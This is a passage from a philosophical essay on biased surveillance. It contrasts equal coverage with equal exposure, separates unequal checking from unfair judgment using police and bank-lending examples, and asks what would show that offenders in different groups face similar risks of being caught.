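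Equal surveillance also solves only part of the problem. Suppose a camera van spends 90 days a year on East Street and 10 on West Street. Police could even this out by adding 80 days on West Street. East Street's shoppers would no longer be singled out, and they would gain allies against the cameras if West Street's shoppers disliked them too. But East Street's shoppers would be scanned as often as before, and total surveillance would rise from 100 days a year to 180. If police instead spent 50 days on each street, East Street's exposure would fall, but so might its protection if it had more crime than West Street.

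Surveillance that covers everyone equally can still affect people unequally. Hadjimatheou points out that street CCTV is untargeted while recording but becomes targeted when an officer chooses which footage to watch. Software may also make more mistakes with some groups, and a body scanner intrudes more on a passenger with a prosthesis. In an example from Loi and colleagues, cameras are placed evenly, but police still send more officers to minority neighbourhoods if more violent crime happens there.

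### Unequal scrutiny

In many false alerts, bias makes an ordinary harm of surveillance worse. A wrongful arrest is wrong whoever suffers it, and it is worse if one group suffers most of them. A sceptic could say that bias never does more than this, but in the speeding example the drivers were speeding and the fines are fair, so there is no existing wrong for bias to make worse. The wrong is that police enforce the rule against one group and let another break it.

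A lender could also be biased in whom it checks. Suppose a bank checks every Black applicant's stated income against tax records but takes white applicants at their word. It applies the same lending rule to everyone and rejects only people it has caught lying, but white applicants can lie with little risk. The bank chooses whom to check unfairly, even though it judges the people it checks fairly. The important distinction, for police and banks alike, is therefore between checking people and judging them.

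Biased surveillance is a wrong of its own kind in the sense that unequal checking and unfair judgment can each occur without the other, so correcting one need not correct the other. But both are wrong under the single principle that the same rules should apply to everyone. Unequal checks are not always worse than a biased loan decision, since losing a home may hurt someone more than several brief stops. They are most serious when the people doing the checking can use force and nobody can opt out, as with police and immigration agents.

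To answer this complaint, a police force would need to show that people who commit the same offence run a similar risk of getting caught, whichever group they belong to. An accuracy test doesn't measure that risk. The Florida study of speeding came close to doing so, but for most crimes nobody knows how many offenders the police never find.
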